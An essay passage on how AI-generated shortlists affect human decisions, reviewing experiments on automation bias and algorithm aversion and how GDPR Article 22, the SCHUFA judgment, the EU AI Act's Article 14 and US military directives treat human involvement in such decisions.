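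The researchers set one measure of success for each task in advance. The drone should not crash, the fire should burn as few tiles as possible, and the label should match the photograph. Participants had no reason to reject these goals, so the experiments tested whether a shortlist helps people reach a given goal, but not whether it lets them pursue a different one.

Suppose one of the green tiles in the wildfire game contained a village. A player might want to put out the fire beside it even if more forest burned elsewhere. But the AI learned only to save tiles, so it might give that fire a score of 0.60, and the rule would stop the player from choosing it. The village could burn while her game score went up, and by the study's measure the shortlist would have succeeded.

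The participants were also mostly members of the public recruited online, and none of their decisions had real consequences. Straitouri and colleagues call their game a "toy" and write that high-stakes uses would need to account for safety and fairness. Faas and colleagues note that their participants faced ten emergencies in ten flights, while a real overseer should see very few. Professional dispatchers or officers might choose better from a shortlist than these participants did, or they might resent it more.

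To find out how a shortlist affects people's values, researchers would need one that leaves out an option some people would prefer on ethical grounds. They could use 12 ambulance plans and recruit dispatchers, county officials and villagers. One group would choose from all 12 and explain their choice. Suppose 40% picked a plan that prevents the longest village waits because they thought it was fairer, even though ambulances would take longer to arrive on average.

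The researchers would randomly assign everyone else to one of four other groups:

- three plans, including the village plan
- three plans without it, with no way to leave the list
- three plans without it, with a right to keep the present arrangement
- three plans without it, with a right to ask for another plan

With random assignment, about 40% of each group would presumably have picked the village plan from the full set. Comparing the first two groups would separate the effect of losing that plan from the effect of having a short list. The other two groups would show how much people who don't know what is missing benefit from a right to reject the options or ask for more.

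After the choice, the researchers would ask everyone how free and how responsible they felt, then reveal all 12 plans and ask who wanted to switch. This would measure something like counterfactual harm, but using each person's own considered choice instead of a correct answer. To give the choice real consequences, they could replace the ambulance plans with ways of dividing an actual donation among charities.

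The drone results suggest that people without the village plan might feel as free and responsible as people who had it. If so, asking people whether they felt in control would not work as a check on the shortlist. But if many people without the village plan asked for a fairer plan without having seen one, the right to ask for other plans could protect their values even when the shortlist criteria left those values out.

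## Do people notice when the options they are offered are bad?

A right to ask for another plan helps the official only if she notices that something is wrong with the plans she has. Experiments with other kinds of automated advice suggest that she might not, even with the evidence in front of her. People miss mistakes in anywhere from a few percent of cases to well over half, depending on the task and on what the researchers count. Most of these experiments test whether people catch a wrong answer that the software shows them. It is probably harder to notice that a good plan is missing from the list.

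### What counts as automation bias

Automation bias, which the EU's AI Act mentions by name, can lead to two kinds of mistake. A commission error means acting on wrong machine advice. The official makes one if she picks North because the screen shows an eight-minute average, even though an experienced dispatcher has just shown her records that point to 12 minutes. An omission error means missing something because the machine did not flag it. She makes one if she never reads the roads department's notice about the bridge because the software usually flags closures.

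Anchoring is the pull that a first number exerts on later estimates, whether it comes from a machine, a colleague or a price tag. Researchers often measure it as

*weight of advice* = (*final estimate* − *first estimate*) / (*advice* − *first estimate*)

If the official first guesses 12 minutes, sees the software's estimate of 8 and settles on 10, the weight is (10 − 12) / (8 − 12), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

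Complacency means monitoring a system too little because it usually works. The official could be complacent for years without making a mistake, as long as the software made none.

Relying on software can be sensible. Suppose the software is right in 90 cases out of 100, its user is right in 70, and she can't tell which cases it gets wrong. If she always follows it, she makes 10 mistakes instead of 30. An experiment that counts only how often people follow wrong advice can't distinguish sensible reliance from bias. To do that, it must also give people evidence they could have used to catch the mistake.

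### The student pilots

The best-known early experiment did provide such evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people using a simple flight simulator with and without a computer that monitored the instruments for them. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and map were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid announced 88 correctly, missed six and gave wrong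 instructions for six.

| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 correct | 71.9 correct |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.4 missed | 0.2 missed |
| 6 with wrong instructions | 3.9 wrong instructions followed | No instructions to follow |
| All 100 | 88.7 correct | 83.7 correct |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it didn't announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Neither group received a prompt for these events, so the difference came from having an aid the rest of the time. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or map would have shown that these were wrong. They underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% on average when it was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in giving instructions.

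According to the abstract of the 1999 article, people without the aid did better. In the NASA figures, this is true only of the events that the aid missed. Over the whole task, the aid raised the score by five points. A student who followed every instruction and never looked at a gauge would have got 88 events right, almost exactly as many as the students with the aid did. Those students checked some of the time, but they lost whatever they gained from checking through slips on events that the aid had announced correctly.

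### Professionals with a wrong suggestion

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, over half of them with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Each person judged 20 images alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with estimates from a real AI model. The model did well on about half the images. In each round, participants had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

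The AI improved their estimates on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But a common form of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells, so it also matters whether an estimate falls on the correct side of that threshold. People switched from the correct side to the wrong side 38 times when the AI's estimate was on the wrong side, and from the wrong side to the correct side 29 times when the AI's estimate was on the correct side. Switching to agree with the AI therefore made their judgements of whether a sample was fit for sequencing slightly worse overall.

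Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 harmful switches by all 560 assessments and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. This understates the problem, because the 560 include cases where a harmful switch was impossible. One could happen only when the professional was right at first and the AI was wrong. However, some of the 38 switches may have been ordinary inconsistency, since people who judge an image twice don't always give the same answer, and no group judged the images twice without AI for comparison.

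People's final estimates gave a weight of 0.44 to the AI's advice and 0.55 to their own earlier estimates. This may be sensible, since it is reasonable to give half the weight to an equally good adviser. More worryingly, the AI's advice still pulled people's estimates towards it when it was poor, although less strongly.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a far larger effect. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the product a good reputation, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These drops overstate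 the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the help from correct ones, but experience still gave the radiologists only partial protection.

### Which mistakes do people catch?

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Participants saw a value "according to the AI" and judged whether it was correct, with the table and the rules for reading it on the same page. The researchers had planted several kinds of error.

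People caught 82% of the values with a misspelt number and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke a rule about what counts as a company's emissions. They could see the table every time, but to catch this last kind of error they also had to understand what the numbers meant. An official would probably notice a plan that lists nine ambulances instead of ten. She is less likely to notice that a simulator has matched patients with lungs they can't receive, even if a published percentage shows the error, as it did in the lung case.

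Beck and colleagues also tested whether people correct less when correcting takes work. Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer values and let more wrong ones through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this result as an example of mental shortcuts contributing to automation bias. But these participants also rejected fewer correct values, and their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. That difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model.

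The official's two kinds of mistake may have very different consequences. Rejecting a good list loses the county some computing time and perhaps a week, while accepting a bad one may leave people waiting too long for ambulances all year. A form required only when she rejects a list could therefore do harm even if she made the same total number of mistakes.

Participants in such experiments often have no stake in the task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. The choice of participants may explain part of the bias, but the radiologists in the mammography experiment were experts and showed it too.

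### When people reject good advice

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good options. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when the machine is more reliable. An official with this tendency might reject a good shortlist and keep a worse arrangement.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested for both mistakes. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under, who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail and decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Half the advice came with a note that its source had been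 extensively tested, and the rest with a note that testing was still under way.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, where people could see enough to check it, the results were as follows:

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 9.0% of rounds | 3.9% of rounds |
| Did not switch after correct advice | 45.1% of rounds | 44.4% of rounds |

The first row includes rounds where the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, the public followed it 18% of the time and the cadets 8%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

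They treat the second row as algorithm aversion and conclude that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The figures are probably too high, though. Members of the public faced five easy aircraft each and got AI advice on about 45% of their rounds, which would make about 1,580 rounds. The published total is 1,592, so it seems to include rounds where the advice matched the person's first answer and they had nothing to change.

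The cadets also paid more attention to the quality of the source, changing their answers almost twice as often when it was well tested as when it was not. Testing made hardly any difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI may be the reason, but they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did.

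Doctors sometimes gain little from software that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had access may have distrusted the model, or they may not have known how to question it.

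Doctors don't always copy what software gives them, either. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tested a chatbot used to prepare for real consultations with specialists. They found no detectable difference in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans between the clinical notes of doctors who had its help and those who didn't. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the doctors would have spotted a mistake in what the chatbot wrote.

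People can also trust a machine selectively. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for following an algorithm's advice when it matches a stereotype. An official who believes that people in a poor village call ambulances for trivial reasons might accept a plan that cuts their ambulance cover but question one that improves it. If she accepts half of the plans she sees, she will not seem too trusting or too sceptical of software, so a reviewer would have to compare which plans she accepts. A shortlist can make the bias harder to detect, because she can pick the plan that fits her prejudice and truthfully say that the software proposed it.

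### Noticing what isn't there

When the software recommends a bad plan, the official can check it by driving the route, asking a dispatcher or looking at a map. She can't check a good plan that the software has dropped, because she doesn't see it. The typical failure with a shortlist is therefore an omission error, and it is harder to avoid than the ones in the flight simulator, where the students who missed an event still had a gauge in the red zone on their screen.

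A medical experiment gives some idea of what happens when software leaves something out. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 hospital clinicians to treat patients who were struggling to breathe. There were three possible causes, each with its own treatment, and a patient could have any combination of them. The clinicians first treated three patients alone and then six with AI. Half of them saw all the AI's predictions. For the others, the software withheld the wrong predictions, along with a few right ones, and showed a message that the model "defers to you". These are the results for the causes where the AI's prediction was wrong or the software would have withheld it:

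| | Without AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that they gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the AI from causing unnecessary treatment, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without the AI. They had to confirm beforehand that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Perhaps some still read it as a sign that the patient didn't have it, or the causes shown with a prediction came to mind more easily.

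The official is in a weaker position than these clinicians, who knew all three possible causes and could see on the screen where the AI had given no answer. Her shortlist doesn't show which plans it leaves out, and she may never have thought of them. The experiment doesn't measure how often she would miss a better plan, but it suggests that people may be less careful with software than without it, even when they are explicitly warned.

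In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested a list more directly. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans. One group worked alone. The others had help from GPT-4, a 2023 language model, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Everyone could type in any diagnosis.

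When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists still gave it as their answer 63% of the time if its justification was sound and 80% of the time if it was flawed. When they were shown a single wrong diagnosis instead of a list, they gave it only 25% to 31% of the time. The researchers report consistent results when they judged all five diagnoses instead of just the first. This suggests that doctors often stayed within the list even when it didn't include the right answer.

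The three forms of help were wrong about different patients, so this is weaker evidence against ranked lists than it looks. The list's top diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and the single diagnosis was wrong in five. If the list happened to be wrong in cases that also mislead doctors, doctors might have given the same wrong answers without it.

Removing the ranking might help, since the software would no longer mark one option as best. None of the experiments described here compares an unranked list with a single recommendation when the software can be wrong. The drone experiment came close, because its lists were unranked. But the software never removed an action that could save the drone, so the experiment couldn't show whether people with several options are better at avoiding a bad one.

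Without such a test, we can only reason about what would probably happen. If the software ranks North above Central by mistake, hiding the ranking makes the official more likely to choose Central. If the simulator wrongly treats the bridge as open and all three plans depend on it, hiding the ranking does not help.

### What helps, and by how much?

Better software would leave fewer mistakes to catch, but people may also catch a smaller share of them. Kahn and colleagues quote a review which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Suppose a county official's old tool produces 20 bad lists in 100 and she catches ten. A new tool produces only five, but she has grown used to good lists and catches one. The county is better off because four bad lists get through instead of ten, but her checking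 now prevents one bad decision per 100 lists instead of ten.

A more direct remedy is for the official to decide what she wants before she opens the list. She might write down that a station across the river must stay open and that no village should wait more than 25 minutes. If all three plans close the station, she has a reason to ask what happened to the other plans. Her notes can help her check for a missing plan that she has thought of, but they won't help her find the one plan in 30 million that nobody foresaw.

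In the aircraft experiment, few participants switched to a wrong answer after first giving their own. This seems encouraging, but everyone answered first, so we can't tell how much doing so protected them. It may also have led some people to keep a wrong first answer despite good advice. Answering first also takes time, which is a serious drawback in an emergency when a planning tool is meant to give a commander options in under a minute.

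Another idea is to show the evidence for and against each option. The closest test is by Spitzer and colleagues, who gave radiologists a ranked list that justified each diagnosis but didn't systematically give the evidence against it. These radiologists scored 2.5 percentage points higher than those without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Radiologists who instead saw step-by-step reasoning for a single diagnosis scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those given a diagnosis without reasoning.

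Some of that gain may have come from better answers, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it gave its reasoning and 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis. The reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this, but no significant advantage in another that was limited to cases where all three forms were equally right or wrong. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Explanations also take time to read. The list with justifications averaged 209 words per patient, compared with 63 for the single diagnosis.

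Training could show people a system's known mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. Beck and colleagues tested this by giving half their participants three wrong AI values first and the other half three right ones. This made no meaningful difference to how well participants judged the next seven values, perhaps because three examples are too few.

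Longer experience with decision-support tools looks more promising. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who had never used such a tool missed a larger share of the needed treatments when the AI withheld its prediction than when they worked alone, an increase of 13 percentage points. For clinicians who had used one, the increase was two points. But the experienced group included more physicians and more older people, and the researchers didn't test whether the difference between the groups was statistically significant. For shortlists, people would probably need to practise on lists with a good plan missing, because skill at spotting wrong figures may not help them notice a missing option.

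A county could also consider people's attitudes to AI when choosing reviewers. In the emissions experiment, people who disliked AI and automation were more accurate than those who liked them, because they accepted fewer wrong values. They also rejected more correct values, so one or two sceptics could be useful on a committee, but a committee made up entirely of sceptics might reject good plans.

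More time seems to make mistakes smaller but not rarer, at least among the pathology professionals. They made 19 harmful switches with the ten-second countdown and the same number without it, but their estimates after those switches were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without. With so few cases, this difference could be chance. The professionals also gave the AI's advice more weight when time was short. In the emissions experiment, people who took longer were somewhat more accurate once the analysis accounted for other differences, but they chose their own pace, so they may just have been more careful.

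Making someone personally accountable is perhaps the easiest remedy for organisations to adopt. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested it on airline pilots in a simulated cockpit and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more. Other research has found that holding people accountable for accuracy does reduce automation bias, so the evidence is mixed. In the emissions experiment, offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants did not change accuracy.

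Accountability can also lead people to look for a choice they can defend instead of a good one. When Simonson's students expected others to judge their choice, they were more likely to pick the product that a decoy made easy to defend. An official who expects to answer for her decision may check the bridge, or she may pick the plan the software marks "recommended" because nobody can blame her for following the recommendation.

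## What does the law require of the person who picks?

An official who protects herself by following the software's recommendation still signs the decision. Several laws give the people affected rights against automated decisions that they don't have against human ones, so it matters to them whether a court would treat the decision as hers.

The law's requirements depend largely on what the software narrows. Suppose the county uses software to rank 200 applications for a job as an emergency dispatcher, and a manager interviews the top five and hires one. The county also uses similar software to cut thousands of ambulance plans to three. A person makes the final choice in both cases, but European law protects the job applicants far better than it protects the villagers the ambulances serve.

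### A credit score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

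The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the law by putting a person at the end of the process and saying that the person decided. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen*, which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency involved.

SCHUFA uses personal data to score people on how likely they are to repay a loan, and sells the scores to lenders. A lender turned down a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her her score and explained its method in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that lenders made the actual decisions.

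The court disagreed. It held that Article 22 has three conditions, and that the score met them all:

- There must be a decision. The court read this word broadly enough to include calculating a score.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that software had produced the score.
- It must have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

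The CJEU treats producing a credit score as a decision in itself when the score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit. The court also pointed out that if the score were only a "preparatory act", the agency that produced it wouldn't have to explain how it worked, and the bank, which might have to, generally wouldn't know.

Whether a credit score legally counts as a decision now depends on how someone else uses it. Nathan Genicot points out in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) that the same score could be a decision when one bank relies on it alone and not when another treats it as one factor among many. This is a problem for the credit agency, which has to inform people before it processes their data but can't know every later use. One solution he considers is to treat all credit scores as decisions.

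### The people left off the list

The manager meets the five finalists and can form her own view of them, so the software's ranking may have little influence on which one she hires. She never hears of the other 195 applicants and so can't hire them, whereas a bank could in principle lend to someone with a low SCHUFA score. For those applicants, the ranking is therefore at least as decisive as SCHUFA's score. On this reasoning, the county made automated decisions about the 195 applicants and human decisions about the five finalists.

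This extends the judgment, which concerned a score that one company passed to another. The extension is modest because the GDPR's introduction gives online recruiting "without any human intervention" as an example of an automated decision.

Under SCHUFA, the test seems to be how the manager uses the full list in practice, so it may not be enough for the county to reply that she can open it whenever she likes. If she regularly hires people from outside the top five, the ranking doesn't determine the outcome. But a court could well find that the ranking is decisive in almost all cases if she has done so only twice in 100 recruitments, though the judges in SCHUFA set no percentage. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the judgment as applying even when the person making the final decision has real power to decide otherwise.

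The reasoning doesn't apply to the ambulance plans. Article 22 protects a person when somebody makes a decision about them, but the ambulance software compares sites, not people. A villager who waits 30 minutes for an ambulance is seriously affected, but no software assessed her, so she can't use Article 22 to find out why plan C never appeared on the list.

Article 22 could apply to ranking patients for an organ, but not to setting the general rules for that ranking. If a European country used the American lung score, ranking a patient for a particular lung would evaluate her health and largely determine whether she got an offer. That would probably count as an automated decision if doctors nearly always followed the ranking. The country would then need a legal basis for it, with stricter conditions because the score uses health data. But when a committee decides that urgency should count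 for 25 points, it sets a general rule rather than deciding about a particular patient. Article 22 would not apply to the simulations that informed the rule, where the American blood-type error occurred.

### When does a person's involvement count?

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, tries to define how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement are meaningful. The Act also allows most automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health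 records.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, had already addressed token involvement in its AI guidance under the earlier law. It expected reviewers to weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

California's privacy agency finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and companies already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover businesses that use it for important decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and healthcare, but only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

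| Law | When the decision counts as human | The manager's shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR after SCHUFA | The automated output does not play a determining role | Human for the five, probably automated for the 195 |
| UK Act of 2025 | A person is meaningfully involved in taking the decision | Probably the same, unless regulations provide otherwise |
| California's rules, if a company were hiring | A person can interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information and can change the decision | Human for the five, but hard to argue for applicants whose files nobody opened |

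An earlier draft of the Californian rules also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human decision. That wording would have covered the shortlist even if the manager had studied every finalist carefully. The final version is easier for companies to apply, but it gives them a strong reason to claim that a person was involved, because a successful claim exempts them from the rules.

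### Article 14, duty by duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act doesn't settle who made a decision. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text, which lists five things that the people responsible for oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies them to the official choosing an ambulance plan, assuming her software counts as high-risk.

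| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the official |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the simulator replays last year's roads, so she can doubt its figures when a bridge closes |
| Remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | She has had training or sees a warning about automation bias |
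| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that "8 minutes" is a predicted average, and how far off it could be |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can reject all three plans and keep the present arrangement |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | She can halt the search, though it has usually finished before she sees the list |

The fourth duty matters most for a shortlist because it rules out software that forces her to pick one of the three. It lets her disregard the list but doesn't entitle her to a better one, and Article 14 doesn't mention options that the system considered and dropped. A lawyer could argue that discarding a plan is also an "output" that she must be able to reverse, so she would need some way to see what the software discarded. The wording allows that reading but doesn't clearly require it.

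Under Article 14, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That purpose is also narrower than preserving choice, so a list of three safe plans that differ at only one site could meet the standard and still leave the official almost nothing to decide.

Almost none of this binds the official personally. Article 14 puts the duties on the provider, the company that supplies the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the county, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The county is therefore at fault if it gives her ten minutes and no analyst.

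For one kind of system, software that identifies people remotely (for example, by their faces), the Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate. The same rule would help less with a shortlist, because two officials reading the same three plans would both be unaware of any plan the simulation had left out.

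### Writing a bias into law

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias, and it names only automation bias. The legislative history barely explains why. Laux and Ruschemeier find several problems with turning a concept from psychology into a legal duty.

First, the law may make the wrong party responsible for automation bias. The company that provides the system controls the screen and the instructions, but research also links the bias to workload, training, accountability and the working environment, which the county controls as the deployer. Since only the provider's duties mention the bias, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should interpret the deployer's duty to train and support its staff as covering it too.

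It is also unclear what "aware" requires. A provider might only display a notice that people tend to over-rely on software. The student pilots described earlier had received such a warning and still followed most of the wrong instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier think a notice isn't enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a company that never checks whether its warning works can't know whether it has complied.

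A violation would be hard to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision doesn't show bias, because the official might have been tired or might have weighed the evidence carefully and still picked the wrong plan. Establishing bias usually takes evidence from many decisions or an experiment, which few people bringing a case could afford. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the working conditions and the records, for example by checking whether someone approved outputs too quickly to have read them.

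Even an expert can't tell whether someone over-relied on software without knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. In one example, hiring software invites three of ten women and four of ten men to an interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. If the provider has defined fairness as at least 80%, the result fails, but the employer may look at the candidates and judge it fair. A court would apply discrimination law, which relies less on fixed percentages. If the employer accepts the list, nobody can say whether she over-relied on the software without first agreeing which standard was right. The ambulance official has the same problem when the reasons don't settle which plan is best.

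Article 14 also doesn't mention the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the omission may reflect a choice to accept some human error in order to keep people in charge. But it could encourage companies to design software that makes users too suspicious, which would harm patients or applicants who would have benefited from the machine's advice.

They propose that the technical standards now being written under the Act refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that the required measures can change with the evidence. They think testing each oversight arrangement on real people might be the best approach, but doubt that European lawmakers would want to require something so expensive for every high-risk system.

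### Do these duties apply to a simulation?

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply to anyone yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July according to the National Law Review, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

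After that, they will apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists the stand-alone ones. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe this list as exhaustive, and "policy simulation" isn't on it. Whether a system is on the list depends on the purpose for which the provider intends it.

According to the draft, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system's purpose is on the list, and a provider can't make a system low-risk just by requiring a person to approve its output. This is the opposite of the Californian approach.

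The entry closest to the county's software covers systems that dispatch emergency services or set priorities for dispatching them. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives draft examples on both sides of the line:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Software that predicts how a wildfire will develop and clearly recommends where to send staff, even though people decide | Software that models how wildfires could spread, or identifies areas likely to flood and suggests ways to reduce the damage |
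| Software that sets priorities for distributing limited hours of home care among eligible people | Software that identifies people who need preventive care without influencing who gets it |
| Software that assesses applications for life insurance | Simulations that help an insurer design a new life insurance product |

The ambulance tool falls between the two wildfire examples. It recommends where to station vehicles, which resembles the "pre-positioning assets" in the high-risk example. But it does so once a year, without responding to any particular emergency, which makes it look more like long-term planning. Both readings are plausible, so the county should ask the vendor how it has classified the product and why.

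In the insurance example, the European Commission accepts that product design can set the framework for what insurers offer and at what price. It still leaves simulations used for product design off the high-risk list because they come at an earlier stage and evaluate no individual. By the same logic, software that ranks patients for organs on behalf of a public authority would probably be high-risk, since it resembles the home-care example, but the simulation a committee uses to set the ranking's weights probably wouldn't be. As with Article 22, the law would apply mainly to the ranking of each patient and much less to the choice of weights, which affects every ranking.

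A vendor whose product is on the list can also seek an exemption under Article 6(3), which covers systems that pose no significant risk and meet one of four conditions. One condition is that the system performs only a preparatory task, and a vendor could argue that drawing up a shortlist merely prepares for a human decision. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that the Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly. The draft also rules out splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. If a simulator, a search program and a filter jointly have a material influence on a decision about an individual, they count as one system. The exemption is never available for software that profiles people.

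But the provider decides for itself whether its tool is exempt, and no authority has to check beforehand. Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in this arrangement. Because of automation bias, a tool meant only to support a human judgement can determine it, yet if the provider has classified the tool as exempt, the duty to make people aware of that bias doesn't apply.

### Weapons, but not plans

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, the main policy on autonomy in warfare is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires senior officials to review some of these weapons before development and again before use.

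The directive covers autonomous weapons, and a planning tool isn't a weapon. Suppose software recommends three bridges as targets, a commander picks one and a pilot bombs it. No autonomous weapon was used, so the directive doesn't apply, even though the software chose which bridges the commander considered.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, proposes a standard that would cover more of this process. He argues that the department should stop classifying systems by whether a person is in or on the loop, because the answer depends on which task the loop covers. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but on the loop if the task is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. These labels also set no minimum for what the person has to do, and they draw attention away from people who shaped the process earlier.

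DiNapoli wants the department to require meaningful human control in target development, selection and engagement. Target development means finding and assessing possible targets before anyone chooses one to attack, and he sees the use of AI at this stage as a gap in current regulation. His standard would therefore apply to the software that proposed the three bridges. It is less clear whether it would apply to a tool that compares bomber routes or ways to divide forces, because such plans don't nominate targets, though they can determine who gets hurt.

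One American rule already applies to steps before the final decision. A 2024 White House framework, which DiNapoli quotes, forbids agencies to use AI to remove the human from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. Because a shortlist can inform a decision, this wording seems to require a person in the process that produces it.

Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires a commander who can choose between several military objectives offering a similar advantage to attack the one likely to endanger civilians least. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but most countries have. Suppose the software dropped a fourth bridge, far from any houses, because it would take ten minutes longer to reach, and the commander then picked the safest of the remaining three for civilians. The rule applies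 only when a choice is possible, and it isn't obvious whether the commander could have chosen the fourth bridge. A commander who knew that the software discarded targets for being slightly slower to reach should probably have asked about them.

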